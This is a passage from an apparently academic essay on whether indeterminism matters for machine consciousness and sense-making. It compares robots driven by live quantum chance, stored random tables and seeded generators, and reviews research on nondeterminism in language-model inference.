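Integrated information theory may be compatible with part of the story. A brain with one chip per neuron might keep the causal structure that the theory requires, since *What we are is more than what we do* allows for a conscious silicon brain. The theory conflicts with the story once a central computer takes over the chips' work and sends out the same signals. Tononi and Boly would say that the experience has ended although the behaviour continues. They think computers may soon do everything people do without experiencing anything, so they have to accept that a person's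 sincere reports could continue after the experience had ended.

As chips replace a person's neurons, the person becomes easier to back up. Given his argument about copying, Froese would have to say at what point things stop mattering to them. He could answer that the rest of the body is still mortal, but a surgeon might replace that too.

The argument from indeterminism challenges a crucial assumption at the start of Chalmers's story, that the surgeon has a chip functionally equivalent to a neuron. This takes for granted that the neuron's physical inputs and internal state determine what it does, or at least the probabilities of what it does. Froese and Taguchi deny this for living bodies. If meaning affects how neurons behave, a chip built to reproduce the neuron's physics would leave out that influence, and the person's behaviour might change as the operation went on.

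The earlier example with two meanings shows how it might change. Suppose meaning affects two neurons as it affected the robot's consecutive turns, so that each fires 70 per cent of the time overall but both fire together 53 per cent of the time. The surgeon replaces them with chips that each fire at random 70 per cent of the time. Each chip matches its neuron's average, but the two now fire together only 49 per cent of the time. The surgeon could add a wire to restore the correlation, but the chips still wouldn't respond to the meaning. If the replacements were verified processors, Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem would suggest that consciousness couldn't restore the missing influence by altering their outputs.

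Chance alone would not prevent a chip from replacing a neuron, because if physics fixed the probabilities of the neuron's firing, a chip with a suitable random source could match them. Chalmers's argument therefore tests theories that grant functional equivalence and still deny experience, but it can't refute someone who thinks that meaning changes what neurons do. Experiments might help to settle that dispute. If chips matched neurons on every physical measurement and the person's behaviour still changed systematically, the physical account would be missing something, though it would take further work to show that this was meaning. If the behaviour stayed the same, the case that meaning influences neurons would be much weaker.

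Adding indeterminism would not supply what any of the four arguments against simulated minds says is missing:

| Argument | What it says is missing | Would adding indeterminism supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's storm | The causal powers of the brain | No. A storm model with random inputs still wets nothing |
| Froese on precariousness | An individual existence that can end irrevocably | No. An operator could still back up and restore a machine that used chance |
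| Integrated information theory, as Findlay and colleagues apply it | A unified cause-effect structure in the physical hardware | No. The hardware would need different wiring. Any indeterminism required at the fundamental level would be available to brains and computers alike |
| Rosen, and Jaeger, Roli and Kauffman, on non-computability | An organisation, or an openness to new possibilities, that no fixed set of rules captures | No. Random numbers with computable probabilities don't let a program compute anything new |

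## Live chance, seeded generators and tables of random numbers

An engineer who wants to add chance to a machine has to decide where the random choices will come from. Several sources would make the charger robot's turns look random, but most of them leave the robot as deterministic as before.

Suppose she builds three copies of the robot. They run the same program, which calls for a random choice at every turn, and differ only in what supplies that choice. The *live robot* carries a photon source and a half-silvered mirror, and reads the result as it turns. The *table robot* reads its choices in order from a list in its memory. The *seeded robot* computes its choices from a starting number.

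The live robot goes first and makes sixteen turns, where R is right and L is left:

R R R L L L R L L L L R R R L R

The engineer copies this record into the table robot's memory. She then finds a formula that gives the same sixteen turns and programs it into the seeded robot. When she puts each robot in the same room in the same circumstances, all three follow the same path.

### A generator with sixteen states

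The seeded robot multiplies its current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16:

x → (5x + 3) mod 16.

Its starting number, or *seed*, is 7. Since 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, and 38 leaves a remainder of 6, the next number is 6. Continuing in this way gives

7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4,

and then 7 again, after which the whole cycle repeats. The robot turns left on 8 or more and right on anything lower.

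Programmers call this a linear congruential generator. *Pseudo Random Numbers*, a textbook section on such generators, describes pseudorandom numbers as numbers that can "fool" a battery of statistical tests, and notes that passing depends on the seed, multiplier, increment and modulus.

This small generator passes only the easiest tests of randomness. It gives equal numbers of left and right turns, but it also uses every number from 0 to 15 exactly once per cycle, which sixteen independent draws would do only about once in 880,000 attempts. If the robot turned left on odd numbers and right on even ones, it would alternate between left and right. Someone who knew the formula and the robot's actual turning rule, but not the seed, could work out the robot's place in the cycle from any five consecutive turns and predict every later turn.

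The output of larger generators is much harder to distinguish from chance. The Mersenne Twister, which the programming language Python uses by default, repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps and passes most statistical tests. But someone who knows the method and sees 624 consecutive outputs in full can calculate all the rest. Language models usually select their words using computed numbers of this general kind.

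A fully determined sequence can pass statistical tests for randomness because the tests examine only the numbers. They measure how often each number occurs, which numbers follow which, and how long the runs are, so two identical lists get the same results whatever produced them. Whether a different number could have occurred at some point depends on the physical process that produced the list.

*Algorithmic Randomness*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, describes a stricter standard, under which a sequence is random if it passes every test a computer could perform. No endless sequence from a seeded generator meets this standard, because one possible test is to run the generator and compare the results. The endless output of an ideal quantum device would almost certainly pass, but so would a recording of it, so even this standard can't distinguish live chance from stored chance.

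### RAND's million digits

Researchers used printed tables of random numbers before computers could generate their own. Nautilus' *How and Why Computers Roll Loaded Dice* mentions a table of 40,000 digits that a statistician made from census data in 1927. The best-known table is *A Million Random Digits with 100,000 Normal Deviates*, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, first published in 1955. RAND's researchers needed the digits for Monte Carlo methods, which estimate the answer to a hard problem by running many random trials.

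On its page for the reissue, RAND (2001) explains how an "electronic roulette wheel" produced the digits. A source emitted about 100,000 electrical pulses a second at irregular intervals, while a counter cycled through 32 positions. About once a second, the machine read the counter's position. It discarded twelve of the positions and kept the final digit of the other twenty, so each digit from 0 to 9 corresponded to two positions.

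The machine was biased at first, and engineers had to modify its circuits before it produced the table in May and June 1947. Even then, small biases remained. One block of 125,000 digits, made after the machine had run for a month without adjustment, had an imbalance between odd and even digits that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. RAND corrected this by adding each digit to the corresponding digit on the previous punched card and keeping the last digit of the sum, so that 7 and 8 gave 5. The researchers then tested the result by treating groups of five digits as poker hands. Of 200,000 hands, 60,479 had no repeated digit, compared with an expected 60,480.

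The addition improved the statistics without introducing any chance, since the digits on two cards determine their sums. Good statistics and openness can therefore each occur without the other. The seeded robot's numbers could look perfect even though none of its outcomes were open, and the roulette wheel may have had open outcomes even when its digits were biased.

The digits are fixed now, whether or not those pulses were undetermined in 1947. Someone who opens the book at an unfamiliar page can reasonably give each digit a one in ten chance of being next, but this probability describes what she knows, since the digit is already printed. The table robot's list is also fixed, although a quantum device produced it.

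### Openness, replay and the present situation

| | Live robot | Table robot | Seeded robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the turn open just before it happens?** | Yes, if the quantum event is undetermined | No, the entry is already in memory | No, the current number and the formula fix it |
| **What would happen if the same full physical state recurred?** | Left about half the time | The same turn every time | The same turn every time |
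| **How does the present situation affect the random choice?** | The device produces the choice now, with fixed odds | It can affect which entry the robot reads, but not what the entry contains | It can affect how far the robot has got in the sequence, but not the sequence |
| **What could an observer learn from the turns alone?** | Whether they fit the expected odds | The same, unless the list repeats or the observer has a copy | Possibly the formula, and then every later turn |

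All three robots turn left on the fifth turn. On the standard view of quantum mechanics, the live robot's full physical state just before the turn allowed either direction. On Bohm's theory, it allowed only one. The table robot's memory already held an entry for "left", and the seeded robot's memory held 8, from which the formula gives 11. In the earlier notation, H(B|S) is one bit for the live robot on the standard view and zero for the other two. Meaning could therefore add at most one bit to what the physical state settles about the live robot's turn, and nothing for the other two robots.

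An engineer who can read the memory of the table robot or the seeded robot, and who knows its inputs, can predict its turns without knowing its full physical state. Turing (1950) observed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Digital computers don't magnify small errors like this, because they move between clearly separate states.

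She can reload a robot's memory, return the robot to its starting point and recreate its surroundings, though she can't rewind the world. The table robot and the seeded robot will then repeat their paths, while the live robot will probably soon turn a different way. To make the live robot repeat itself, she would have to feed it the earlier results, which would make it a table robot.

In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Mark Hadley makes a similar comparison using a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea and then either drinks it or doesn't. He says exact replicas set up in the same way would all make the same decision unless they contained a source of true or quantum randomness. However, a reloaded robot taking a different path doesn't prove that its future was open. Reloading the memory doesn't reset the microscopic state of the photon source, and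 in Bohm's theory a difference in that state would explain the different turn.

One of Hadley's automata reads a clock when someone inserts a coin, and decides according to whether the number of nanoseconds is odd or even. The mechanism is deterministic even though its decision depends on exactly when the coin arrives, so a machine can respond to the present without having an open future.

Present events can affect the table robot and the seeded robot too. If a child blocks the seeded robot after its third turn, the program might use an extra number to choose a way round. Every later turn would then use the next number along, so the sixth turn would use 5 instead of 10, and the robot would go right instead of left. The child has changed which number the robot uses at that turn, but not the order of the numbers.

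### Where an influence could act

Suppose that, at the moment the robot turns, the charger's meaning could influence the turn in addition to everything physical. In the live robot, it could do so by affecting the outcome of a quantum event that physics leaves undetermined. In the table robot, it would have to change the stored entry or make the processor misread it, which would require either breaking physical law or acting through a stray chance event in the circuits. Engineers design chips to prevent such events from flipping a bit.

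The table did depend on open events when the engineer recorded it, but an influence then would have come too early to respond to the robot's needs. Suppose she recorded it on Monday and the table robot's battery runs low on Thursday. To send the robot to its charger, the influence would have had to anticipate on Monday that the battery would be low, the charger would be on the left, and the program would have reached the fifth entry.

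The seeded robot leaves even less room for an influence. At most, it could have affected the engineer's choice of seed, which settles all sixteen turns at once. The formula has only sixteen possible seeds, but there are 65,536 possible sequences of sixteen turns, so most sequences can't occur with any seed.

If a real influence has to go beyond the physical facts, as Froese and Taguchi think, it could act at the moment of choice only in the live robot. But having room for such an influence doesn't mean there is one. Unless meaning changes the odds that physics gives, the live robot turns left half the time whatever the charger means to it. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) uses a drone to explain the difference between freedom of movement and control. Each way the drone can move is an opportunity for control, but the remote needs a button or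 joystick for each, and any movement without one is out of control. The quantum device likewise gives the live robot an extra way to vary but no means of controlling it.

The live robot could still make good use of chance, as Briegel and Müller's learning agent does. But the table robot would use its recorded results in the same way, because its program treats them exactly as the live robot's program treats fresh ones.

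Froese's irruption theory faces a further difficulty with this device, because a fair choice between left and right already has the maximum uncertainty of one bit, so motivation couldn't make the individual turns any less predictable. If a device chose left 70 per cent of the time, its turns could become less predictable, because making the odds even would raise the uncertainty from 0.881 bits to 1. But that would violate the odds that quantum mechanics assigns to the device.

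An experimenter could look for an influence of meaning by comparing live robots with table robots whose lists came from the same kind of device. The charger would be on a randomly chosen side in each trial. If meaning raised the live robots' rate of turning towards the charger from 50 to 52 per cent, the expected difference over 10,000 turns of each kind would be nearly three standard errors. Physics predicts no difference. The experimenter would learn little about meaning from a null result, though, since there is no good reason to think that anything matters to these robots.

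Parapsychologists have asked volunteers to influence random number generators by intention alone. In 2006 Holger Bösch, Fiona Steinkamp and Emil Boller analysed 380 such studies and found a very small overall effect, which they thought selective publication could explain. This is evidence against a large effect of intention on outside devices, but the studies didn't directly test chance events inside a person's own brain.

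### Turing and the digits of π

In 1950, Turing discussed a version of the live robot, which he called a digital computer with a "random element". One of its instructions might tell it to throw a die and store the result. He noted that people sometimes described such a machine as having free will, though he wouldn't use the phrase himself. He added that observers can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because basing its choices on the digits of π produces a similar effect.

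The first ten decimal places of π are 1415926535. A robot that turned left on odd digits and right on even ones would go L R L L L R R L L L. An observer would be unlikely to guess the rule, but anyone who did could predict every later turn. The digits of π computed so far look random in statistical tests, but mathematicians haven't proved that all ten digits occur equally often in the long run.

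In a 1951 radio talk, Turing said that a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. A roulette wheel or a supply of radium could produce this appearance, but he thought neither was necessary, since it is easy to design a machine that looks random to people who don't know how it works. He also considered that people might really have free will without their behaviour showing it. Even a perfect imitation would then be a sham, but he didn't know how anyone could find out whether this was so.

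The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, meaning roughly that whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it. She reads his remarks on free will the same way. If free will is response-dependent, a hidden source of random numbers may not matter much. But an observer's response can't settle whether the charger matters to the robot itself.

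Svozil is equally sceptical about proving that a device is random. He calls the standard test suites "of little consolation" and says that any theoretical certificate holds only relative to its assumptions.

The Bell tests mentioned earlier are a stronger check, as Hadley acknowledges, and a simple game shows how they work. Two boxes stand far apart. In each round, each box receives a randomly chosen question, 0 or 1, and must answer 0 or 1 without communicating with the other. They win if their answers match, except that when both questions are 1, the answers must differ. Boxes that read their answers from prepared lists can't win more than 75 per cent of the time on average. Boxes that measure entangled particles can win about 85 per cent of the time.

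An observer who saw a rate of 85 per cent over many rounds could therefore rule out prepared lists, provided the boxes couldn't communicate and the questions were independent of their contents. She still couldn't rule out determinism, because Bohm's theory is deterministic and predicts the same 85 per cent by letting distant particles affect each other instantly. The live robot's left and right turns don't provide even this much evidence, since they come from a single device that nobody questions in this way.

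### Dennett's lottery

Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984) contains the best-known argument that the timing of chance doesn't matter. He compares a lottery that draws the winning ticket after all the tickets have been sold with one that draws it before the sale and keeps the result secret until the end. Each buyer has the same chance of winning in both, so both are equally fair. If the world is deterministic, Dennett suggests, all our lottery tickets were drawn long ago and reach us as we need them, and we are no worse off for that.

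In 1978, Dennett thought indeterminism could be incorporated into an account of deliberation, "even if we cannot yet see what point such an incorporation would have" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Free Will*). He later challenged Bob Doyle, who runs the Information Philosopher website, to explain why quantum chance is better than pseudorandomness. Doyle's answers appear in the site's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge*, and three of them bear on the robots.

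Dennett agreed that the weakness of pseudorandom encryption, mentioned earlier, was a strong reason to prefer quantum randomness. That is a reason to choose true chance over a seeded generator, but it doesn't favour live chance over a table of truly random numbers. The one-time pad, a cipher that is unbreakable when used correctly, relies on random numbers that both parties prepare in advance and keep secret.

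Another answer does distinguish the live robot from the table robot. Philosophers sometimes imagine a controller who wants an agent to act in a certain way and will intervene only if the agent is about to do something else. The controller of a table robot can read the next entry and intervene if it is the wrong one. A live robot has no entry to read, so its controller must either intervene before knowing whether it is necessary or wait until it is too late. The philosopher Robert Kane made a similar point about undetermined choices in 1985.

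Doyle also argues that new ideas need quantum chance, because anything predictable was already implicit in the past. The three sources do differ in how much new information they supply. A perfectly random table of a million digits contains about 3.3 million bits, all created when somebody made the table. For someone who knows the seeded robot's formula, its entire sequence contains only the four bits needed to specify the seed. A live device adds new bits as it runs. But a route to the charger is just as useful and unfamiliar to a robot whether the random number that led to it was generated a second ago or a year ago.

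Dennett's argument therefore holds for the ordinary benefits of chance, as long as nobody looks at the result early. It doesn't settle whether timing matters to an influence of meaning, because a lottery is fair only if the ticket-holders can't influence the draw, and an influence of meaning would have to be more like rigging the draw so that a particular buyer wins. If the draw comes after the sale, a cheat can find out which ticket the buyer holds and rig the draw to match. An early draw prevents this. Froese and Taguchi could accept everything Dennett says about fairness and still insist that the draw has to be late. Dennett could reply that nobody has shown that anything ever rigs it.

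### Whether a hidden difference can matter

If the three robots kept diaries of their sixteen turns, the diaries would be identical. No robot could tell from its diary whether its choices came from a live device, a table or a formula. If live chance gave the robot with the live device a point of view, its diary would not be evidence of this. Hadley concludes that there is no evidence for indeterministic free will and no conceivable test that could distinguish an indeterministic agent from a complicated automaton. He instead offers a model of a deterministic agent that values its independence and sets itself challenges, and so builds up a record of being able to do otherwise.

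However, differences that don't appear in a particular run can still be real, just as a glass that never falls is still fragile. An experimenter could expose Kanai and Ma's playback device by intervening inside it, and the engineer can likewise open the robots' casings and see which one has a photon source. But she can't observe whether the photon could have gone the other way.

Whether this matters to subjectivity depends on what subjectivity requires. If it requires self-maintenance, as enactivists hold, all three robots do equally badly, and replacing a table of random numbers with a photon source doesn't help.

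On Froese and Taguchi's view, the difference could matter, but only if meaning influenced one of the live robot's turns. The table robot would then be repeating the result of an influence on another machine. A single run would not reveal such an influence, but a comparison over thousands of turns should if these influences regularly helped live robots reach their chargers. If no influence acted, the live robot's openness contributed nothing to its behaviour that the table didn't contribute equally well.

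### Block's lookup-table machine

The table robot resembles a more famous machine described by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981. Block imagined programmers who write down a sensible reply for every possible point in every possible conversation up to some limit, such as an hour. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and gives the stored reply. Its conversation might be indistinguishable from a person's, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had already done all the thinking.

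Block's machine stores answers, whereas the table robot stores only random numbers. The table robot needs sixteen bits for sixteen turns, and its program still has to read the sensors, track the battery and work out what to do. A robot built on Block's plan would need a stored movement for every possible history of sensor readings. With only ten on–off sensors, sixteen steps give 2¹⁶⁰ complete histories, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

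Block argues that his machine lacks the right kind of internal processing, and adding live chance wouldn't change that. The programmers could store two sensible replies at every point and select one by measuring a photon. The conversation would be undetermined, but the machine would still only be looking up replies that people had thought of.

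## Nondeterminism in language models and in other hardware

Block's machine can give only the replies that its programmers stored, whereas a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, composes its replies as it goes. People who ask it the same question twice often get different answers. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (Karelin, Nakajima et al., 2025) argues that random number generators don't explain all of this variability, and that large models have acquired an intrinsic indeterminism that classical computers lack. The paper suggests that this indeterminism might give meaning the room that Froese and Taguchi say it needs. Froese is one of the paper's six authors.

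Karelin and colleagues suggest that indeterminism may be necessary for genuine *sense-making*, the enactive term for dealing with the world as something that matters to oneself. They add that a system must also make good use of its randomness, and they don't claim that language models understand what they write. But if they are right about indeterminism, language models, which millions of people already use, have overcome one of the obstacles in Froese and Taguchi's argument.

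### Sampling and rounding

Suppose the charger robot asks a language model which way to turn. The model calculates a score for each word that could come next, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. If yᵢ is the score of word i and T is a setting called the *temperature*, then

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T).

If "left" has a score of 2, "right" has a score of 1 and there are no other candidates, "left" gets a probability of 0.73 when T is 1 and 0.88 when T is 0.5. The program then draws a number between 0 and 1, normally from a seeded generator, and chooses "left" if the number is below that probability. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, describe this step as a deterministic function of the scores and the sampler's state.

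Most of the variety in a chatbot's replies comes from this step, so a robot controlled by a chatbot is a seeded robot. If nobody sets a seed, the program can get one from the operating system, which may generate it from physical noise in the hardware. In that case, a live event would occur at the start of the reply, but the seed would fix every later draw.

Karelin and colleagues mean a different kind of variation. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the word with the highest score and needs no random numbers, but repeated runs can differ. This is partly because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

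An imaginary machine that keeps three significant digits illustrates the effect. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the machine rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Language models often use a number format that keeps only two or three decimal digits.

The order of addition varies because graphics processors divide long sums among many units. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. A processor with only one sum to do gives a + b to one unit and c + d to another, then adds the two results. With four sums, it can keep both units busy by giving each unit whole sums, and a, b, c and d are added from left to right. Both methods are correct, but they can round differently.

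A tiny difference in a score changes the model's choice of word only when two words are nearly tied. If "left" scores 8.001 and "right" scores 8.000, a rounding change of 0.002 can reverse the choice. Each chosen word becomes part of the input for the next, so one reversal can change everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, minor rounding differences near the start can lead to different chains and affect accuracy.

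Karelin and colleagues describe this as noise amplified by chaos. Chaos is deterministic, as the billiard table with the rounded obstacle showed, so amplification can't create openness. Whether the robot's turn was open depends on what caused the first difference in rounding.

### How much the replies vary

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave eight multiple-choice tasks to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and ran each combination ten times. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. When GPT-4o answered college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, it chose the same answer in all ten runs on only half of the questions, and it did not produce the same text every time on any question.

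The study's most striking figure is a gap of up to 70 per cent between best and worst possible performance. No model's score changed that much from one run to another, although Zhao and colleagues describe the gap as one between observed outcomes. For the best possible score, Atil and colleagues counted a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and for the worst, they counted it as wrong if any run got it wrong. Suppose a model answers two questions twice, getting only the first right in one run and only the second right in the other. Both runs score 50 per cent, yet the best possible score is 100 per cent and the worst is zero.

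Atil and colleagues couldn't see inside the companies' servers, so they could only speculate about the cause of the variation. When they ran a small model, Llama-3-8B, on their own graphics processors without the usual techniques for speeding up a shared server, its results were deterministic. This suggested that the model and the processor alone did not cause the variation.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the engineer Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab wrote in September 2025, traced the cause to the order in which the processor adds numbers. He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). From the next token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New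 York City". After he changed how the processor ordered its additions, all 1,000 replies were the same.

### Races between processors and crowds of users

Karelin and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to parallel hardware, where the program doesn't control which unit finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab calls this a common hypothesis and rejects it as an explanation of how trained models behave. The order does vary when several units add their results to the same total as soon as they are ready, an operation called an *atomic add*, but a model generating text rarely needs atomic adds. When Horace He repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit.

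The main cause is the number of other people using the server. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the software chooses how to add numbers based on the size of the batch. The robot's question may therefore get different answers at quiet and busy times. The server always produces the same output for the same set of requests, but each user sees only their own request.

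Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this more widely. With the hardware, software and batch size fixed, he got results identical to the last bit, even from different graphics cards of the same model. He also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of a language model's calculations on several kinds of graphics processor. If someone can calculate the rounding errors in advance, the machine's design specifies them, and Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem would apply to a language model as it does to any other program on a verified chip.

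In Cankaya's experiments, only the number of requests mattered, not what the other users wrote. This may not hold for *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. *DiFR* (2025) notes that limits on how much each part can handle may make a token's route depend on the other requests in the batch.

The earlier notation can express the distinction between openness relative to the program and physical openness. Let P stand for the prompt, the model's weights and its settings, and B for the reply. In the Feynman experiment, someone who knew P was still uncertain which of 80 replies would appear, so H(B|P) could have been as high as log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits. Determinism concerns H(B|S), where S is the full physical state, including every other user, and H(B|S) could be zero even though the replies varied. *Dating the Model* (2026) suggests calling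 the variation "practical non-determinism", because the model itself is a deterministic function and users can't control everything that affects it.

Users could still introduce real chance. If a stranger's decision to send a message at noon was undetermined until noon, it might change the size of a batch and therefore the robot's turn. But this indeterminism would belong to the robot's surroundings, like the child's foot in the first example, and it is hard to see why it should be called intrinsic to the model. It would also be a very poor way for meaning to influence the robot, because the charger's meaning could act through batch sizes only by affecting when strangers send their questions.

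The races that Karelin and colleagues describe are a better candidate for openness inside the machine. Cankaya found real run-to-run variation in some compressed models and traced it to software that used atomic adds. The variation disappeared when Cankaya used different software for the same compressed model. The order of atomic adds depends on which units are waiting for data, what the processor's fast memory contains, and how the chip's temperature and clock speed are changing. Since these are all physical facts, the variation doesn't show that the order was open, although thermal noise might change the outcome of a very close race.

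### Deterministic language models in 2026

Karelin and colleagues wrote that complete determinism "might not be practically possible" for the most advanced models, but engineers have since made it much more practical. SGLang and vLLM are the two most widely used open programs for serving language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang in the same month as Thinking Machines Lab's article, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* explains how to turn on a similar mode by setting one variable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes software that produces bit-for-bit identical results throughout training and use, with "minimal performance overhead".

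These modes don't yet work perfectly. Qin and colleagues ran the same prompts alone and in batches of different sizes, and counted how often the model's full set of scores for the next word matched to the last bit:

| Serving program and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 of 296 | 70 of 296 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| SGLang, default | 156 of 296 | 81 of 296 |
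| SGLang, deterministic | 296 of 296 | 206 of 296 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 296 of 296 |

Qin and colleagues wrote their own program, Vosti, and used software to check a mathematical proof that other requests on the server can't affect its replies, assuming that certain components, such as the compiler, work correctly. Vosti's replies matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it runs more slowly than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

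Speed is the main reason for leaving the variation in place. Zhao and colleagues found that the standard fix could reduce a server's text output by up to 74 per cent. In January 2026, *LLM-42* reported that people mostly used deterministic modes for debugging and verification, not for serving the public. The slowdown has since become smaller. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a method that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the default, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. Image generators are further behind, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known equivalent fix that has been evaluated for them.

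### Can the randomness be removed?

Karelin and colleagues propose a test for lifelike autonomy. A system passes if it is irreducibly random and still produces meaningful output that suits its context. It fails if removing the randomness would not affect its behaviour, because the randomness then has no constructive role.

The test is too easy to pass if any change in output counts as a change in behaviour. Removing the rounding variation from the Feynman experiment replaced 80 different replies with one, so the variation would pass. By the same standard, a keyboard fault that sometimes doubled a letter would have a constructive role in the typist's writing. The test is more useful if "behaviour" means what the system can do, such as answering questions correctly and adapting to what people say.

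On this reading, the rounding variation probably fails. A model that says "Queens, New York" every time is no worse at biography than one that occasionally says "New York City". Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on an ordinary server changed the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, but there is no reason to expect the new answers to be better. Their own method is as accurate on these problems as SGLang's deterministic mode, but both are deterministic, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the default mode has a small advantage.

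Removing the variation can also make training more stable. In reinforcement learning, one program runs the model to generate answers, and another adjusts the model to make the successful answers more likely. If the two programs round differently, the model is in effect trained on answers from a slightly different model. In He's experiment, the model's scores collapsed partway through training unless he corrected for this mismatch, but training ran smoothly when both programs gave bitwise identical results. Xin and colleagues also saw a default run collapse while a deterministic one stayed stable.

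Karelin and colleagues give two reasons to think the randomness is constructive. The first is that it appeared at about the same time as recent gains in performance. But larger models need more parallel hardware and busier servers, which would produce more variation whether or not it helped. The second is work from 1995 by Nick Jakobi and colleagues, who added noise to simulations while evolving robot controllers so that the controllers would cope better with the real world. The noise has a real benefit there, but a seeded generator can supply it.

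The same applies to sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls variability the "heartbeat" of artificial cognition in its title, and a model that can give several answers to a question has advantages over one that always gives the same answer. A better version of the test would therefore replace live random numbers with seeded ones instead of removing randomness altogether. If the system did just as well, the test would show that it needs variety but not that its future has to be undetermined.

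### A dilemma about competence

Froese's second reason for taking language models seriously doesn't depend on chance. *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (Durt, Froese and Fuchs, 2023) argued that the models reproduce patterns in how people use language, and that much of meaning is already embedded in those patterns. Froese has since moved towards the opposite view. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, he says that language models present embodied cognitive science with a dilemma. Its supporters had long held that only a living being with a meaningful perspective could use language so competently. Now that language models can, either they are sense-makers without a biological body, or such competence never required sense-making.

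Froese accepts the first option. He argues that language models have in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge, the difficulty of giving a machine the background facts that people take for granted. He also argues that past failures of AI no longer support the claim that no machine can tell what is relevant. He thinks the second option would undermine the view that human thought is bound up with lived experience. He concludes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a technological body of their own.

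The second option is easier to accept than he suggests. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, but that doesn't show that flapping has nothing to do with how birds fly. Similarly, human language could depend on lived experience even if a machine can get similar results by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, most of which came from people with such experience.

The argument from competence is also hard to reconcile with the argument from indeterminism. A language model in a deterministic mode is just as fluent. If fluency shows that a model is a sense-maker, then the model that gave the same reply about Feynman 1,000 times is one too. But the prompt and the model's settings completely determined that reply, so meaning could not have influenced it in the way that Froese and Taguchi require. Froese would have to accept either that a sense-maker's sense-making can make no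 difference to its words, or that meaning can have an influence without indeterminism. He could say that meaning had its influence earlier, when people wrote the training text. The model would then resemble the table robot, which repeats the results of events that happened elsewhere.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, start from similar enactive ideas but reach a different conclusion. They accept that language models have impressive abilities and object to dismissing them as mere statistics, but they argue that a language model fails two of the three conditions for being an autonomous agent. The first is *individuality*, which requires an agent to be the product of its own activity. A language model doesn't produce itself, and its activity doesn't directly affect it. After the model outputs a direction for the robot, its weights are unchanged. The second is *normativity*,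 which requires an agent to generate its own norms or goals, while a model's goals come from its training and its users.

The third condition, *interactional asymmetry*, requires an agent to be the origin and continuing source of its dealings with the world. A language model fails this condition only partially, because it waits for a prompt but engineers can put it in a loop that keeps it acting for hours. Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. They credit it with several kinds of embodiment, including its training text and the computers it runs on, so they disagree with Froese mainly over whether such embodiment is enough.

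None of their three conditions involves chance. A model that got its random numbers from a photon detector would still have the same weights after each conversation and would still get its goals from people.

### Mortal computers

The models discussed so far run on ordinary digital processors, which are built to suppress physical noise. Other machines use that noise, or at least don't suppress it. Karelin and colleagues connect language models with one kind of these machines by calling conversations with language models "mortal", because nobody can repeat them exactly. They take the word from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced it in 2022 with a different meaning.

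An ordinary program is immortal in Hinton's sense, because its owner can run it on a new computer if the old one breaks. Hinton proposed giving this up to save energy. In an analogue chip, a voltage can stand for the activity of an artificial neuron, and the conductance of a component (how easily it lets current through) can stand for the strength of a connection. The current is the product of the two, and currents that meet on a wire add up. But no two components are exactly alike. If a conductance that should be 1.00 is 1.03 on one chip and 0.96 on another, strengths learned on the first chip won't work quite as well on the second. When the chip breaks, what it learned is lost, unless engineers have already used its outputs to train another.

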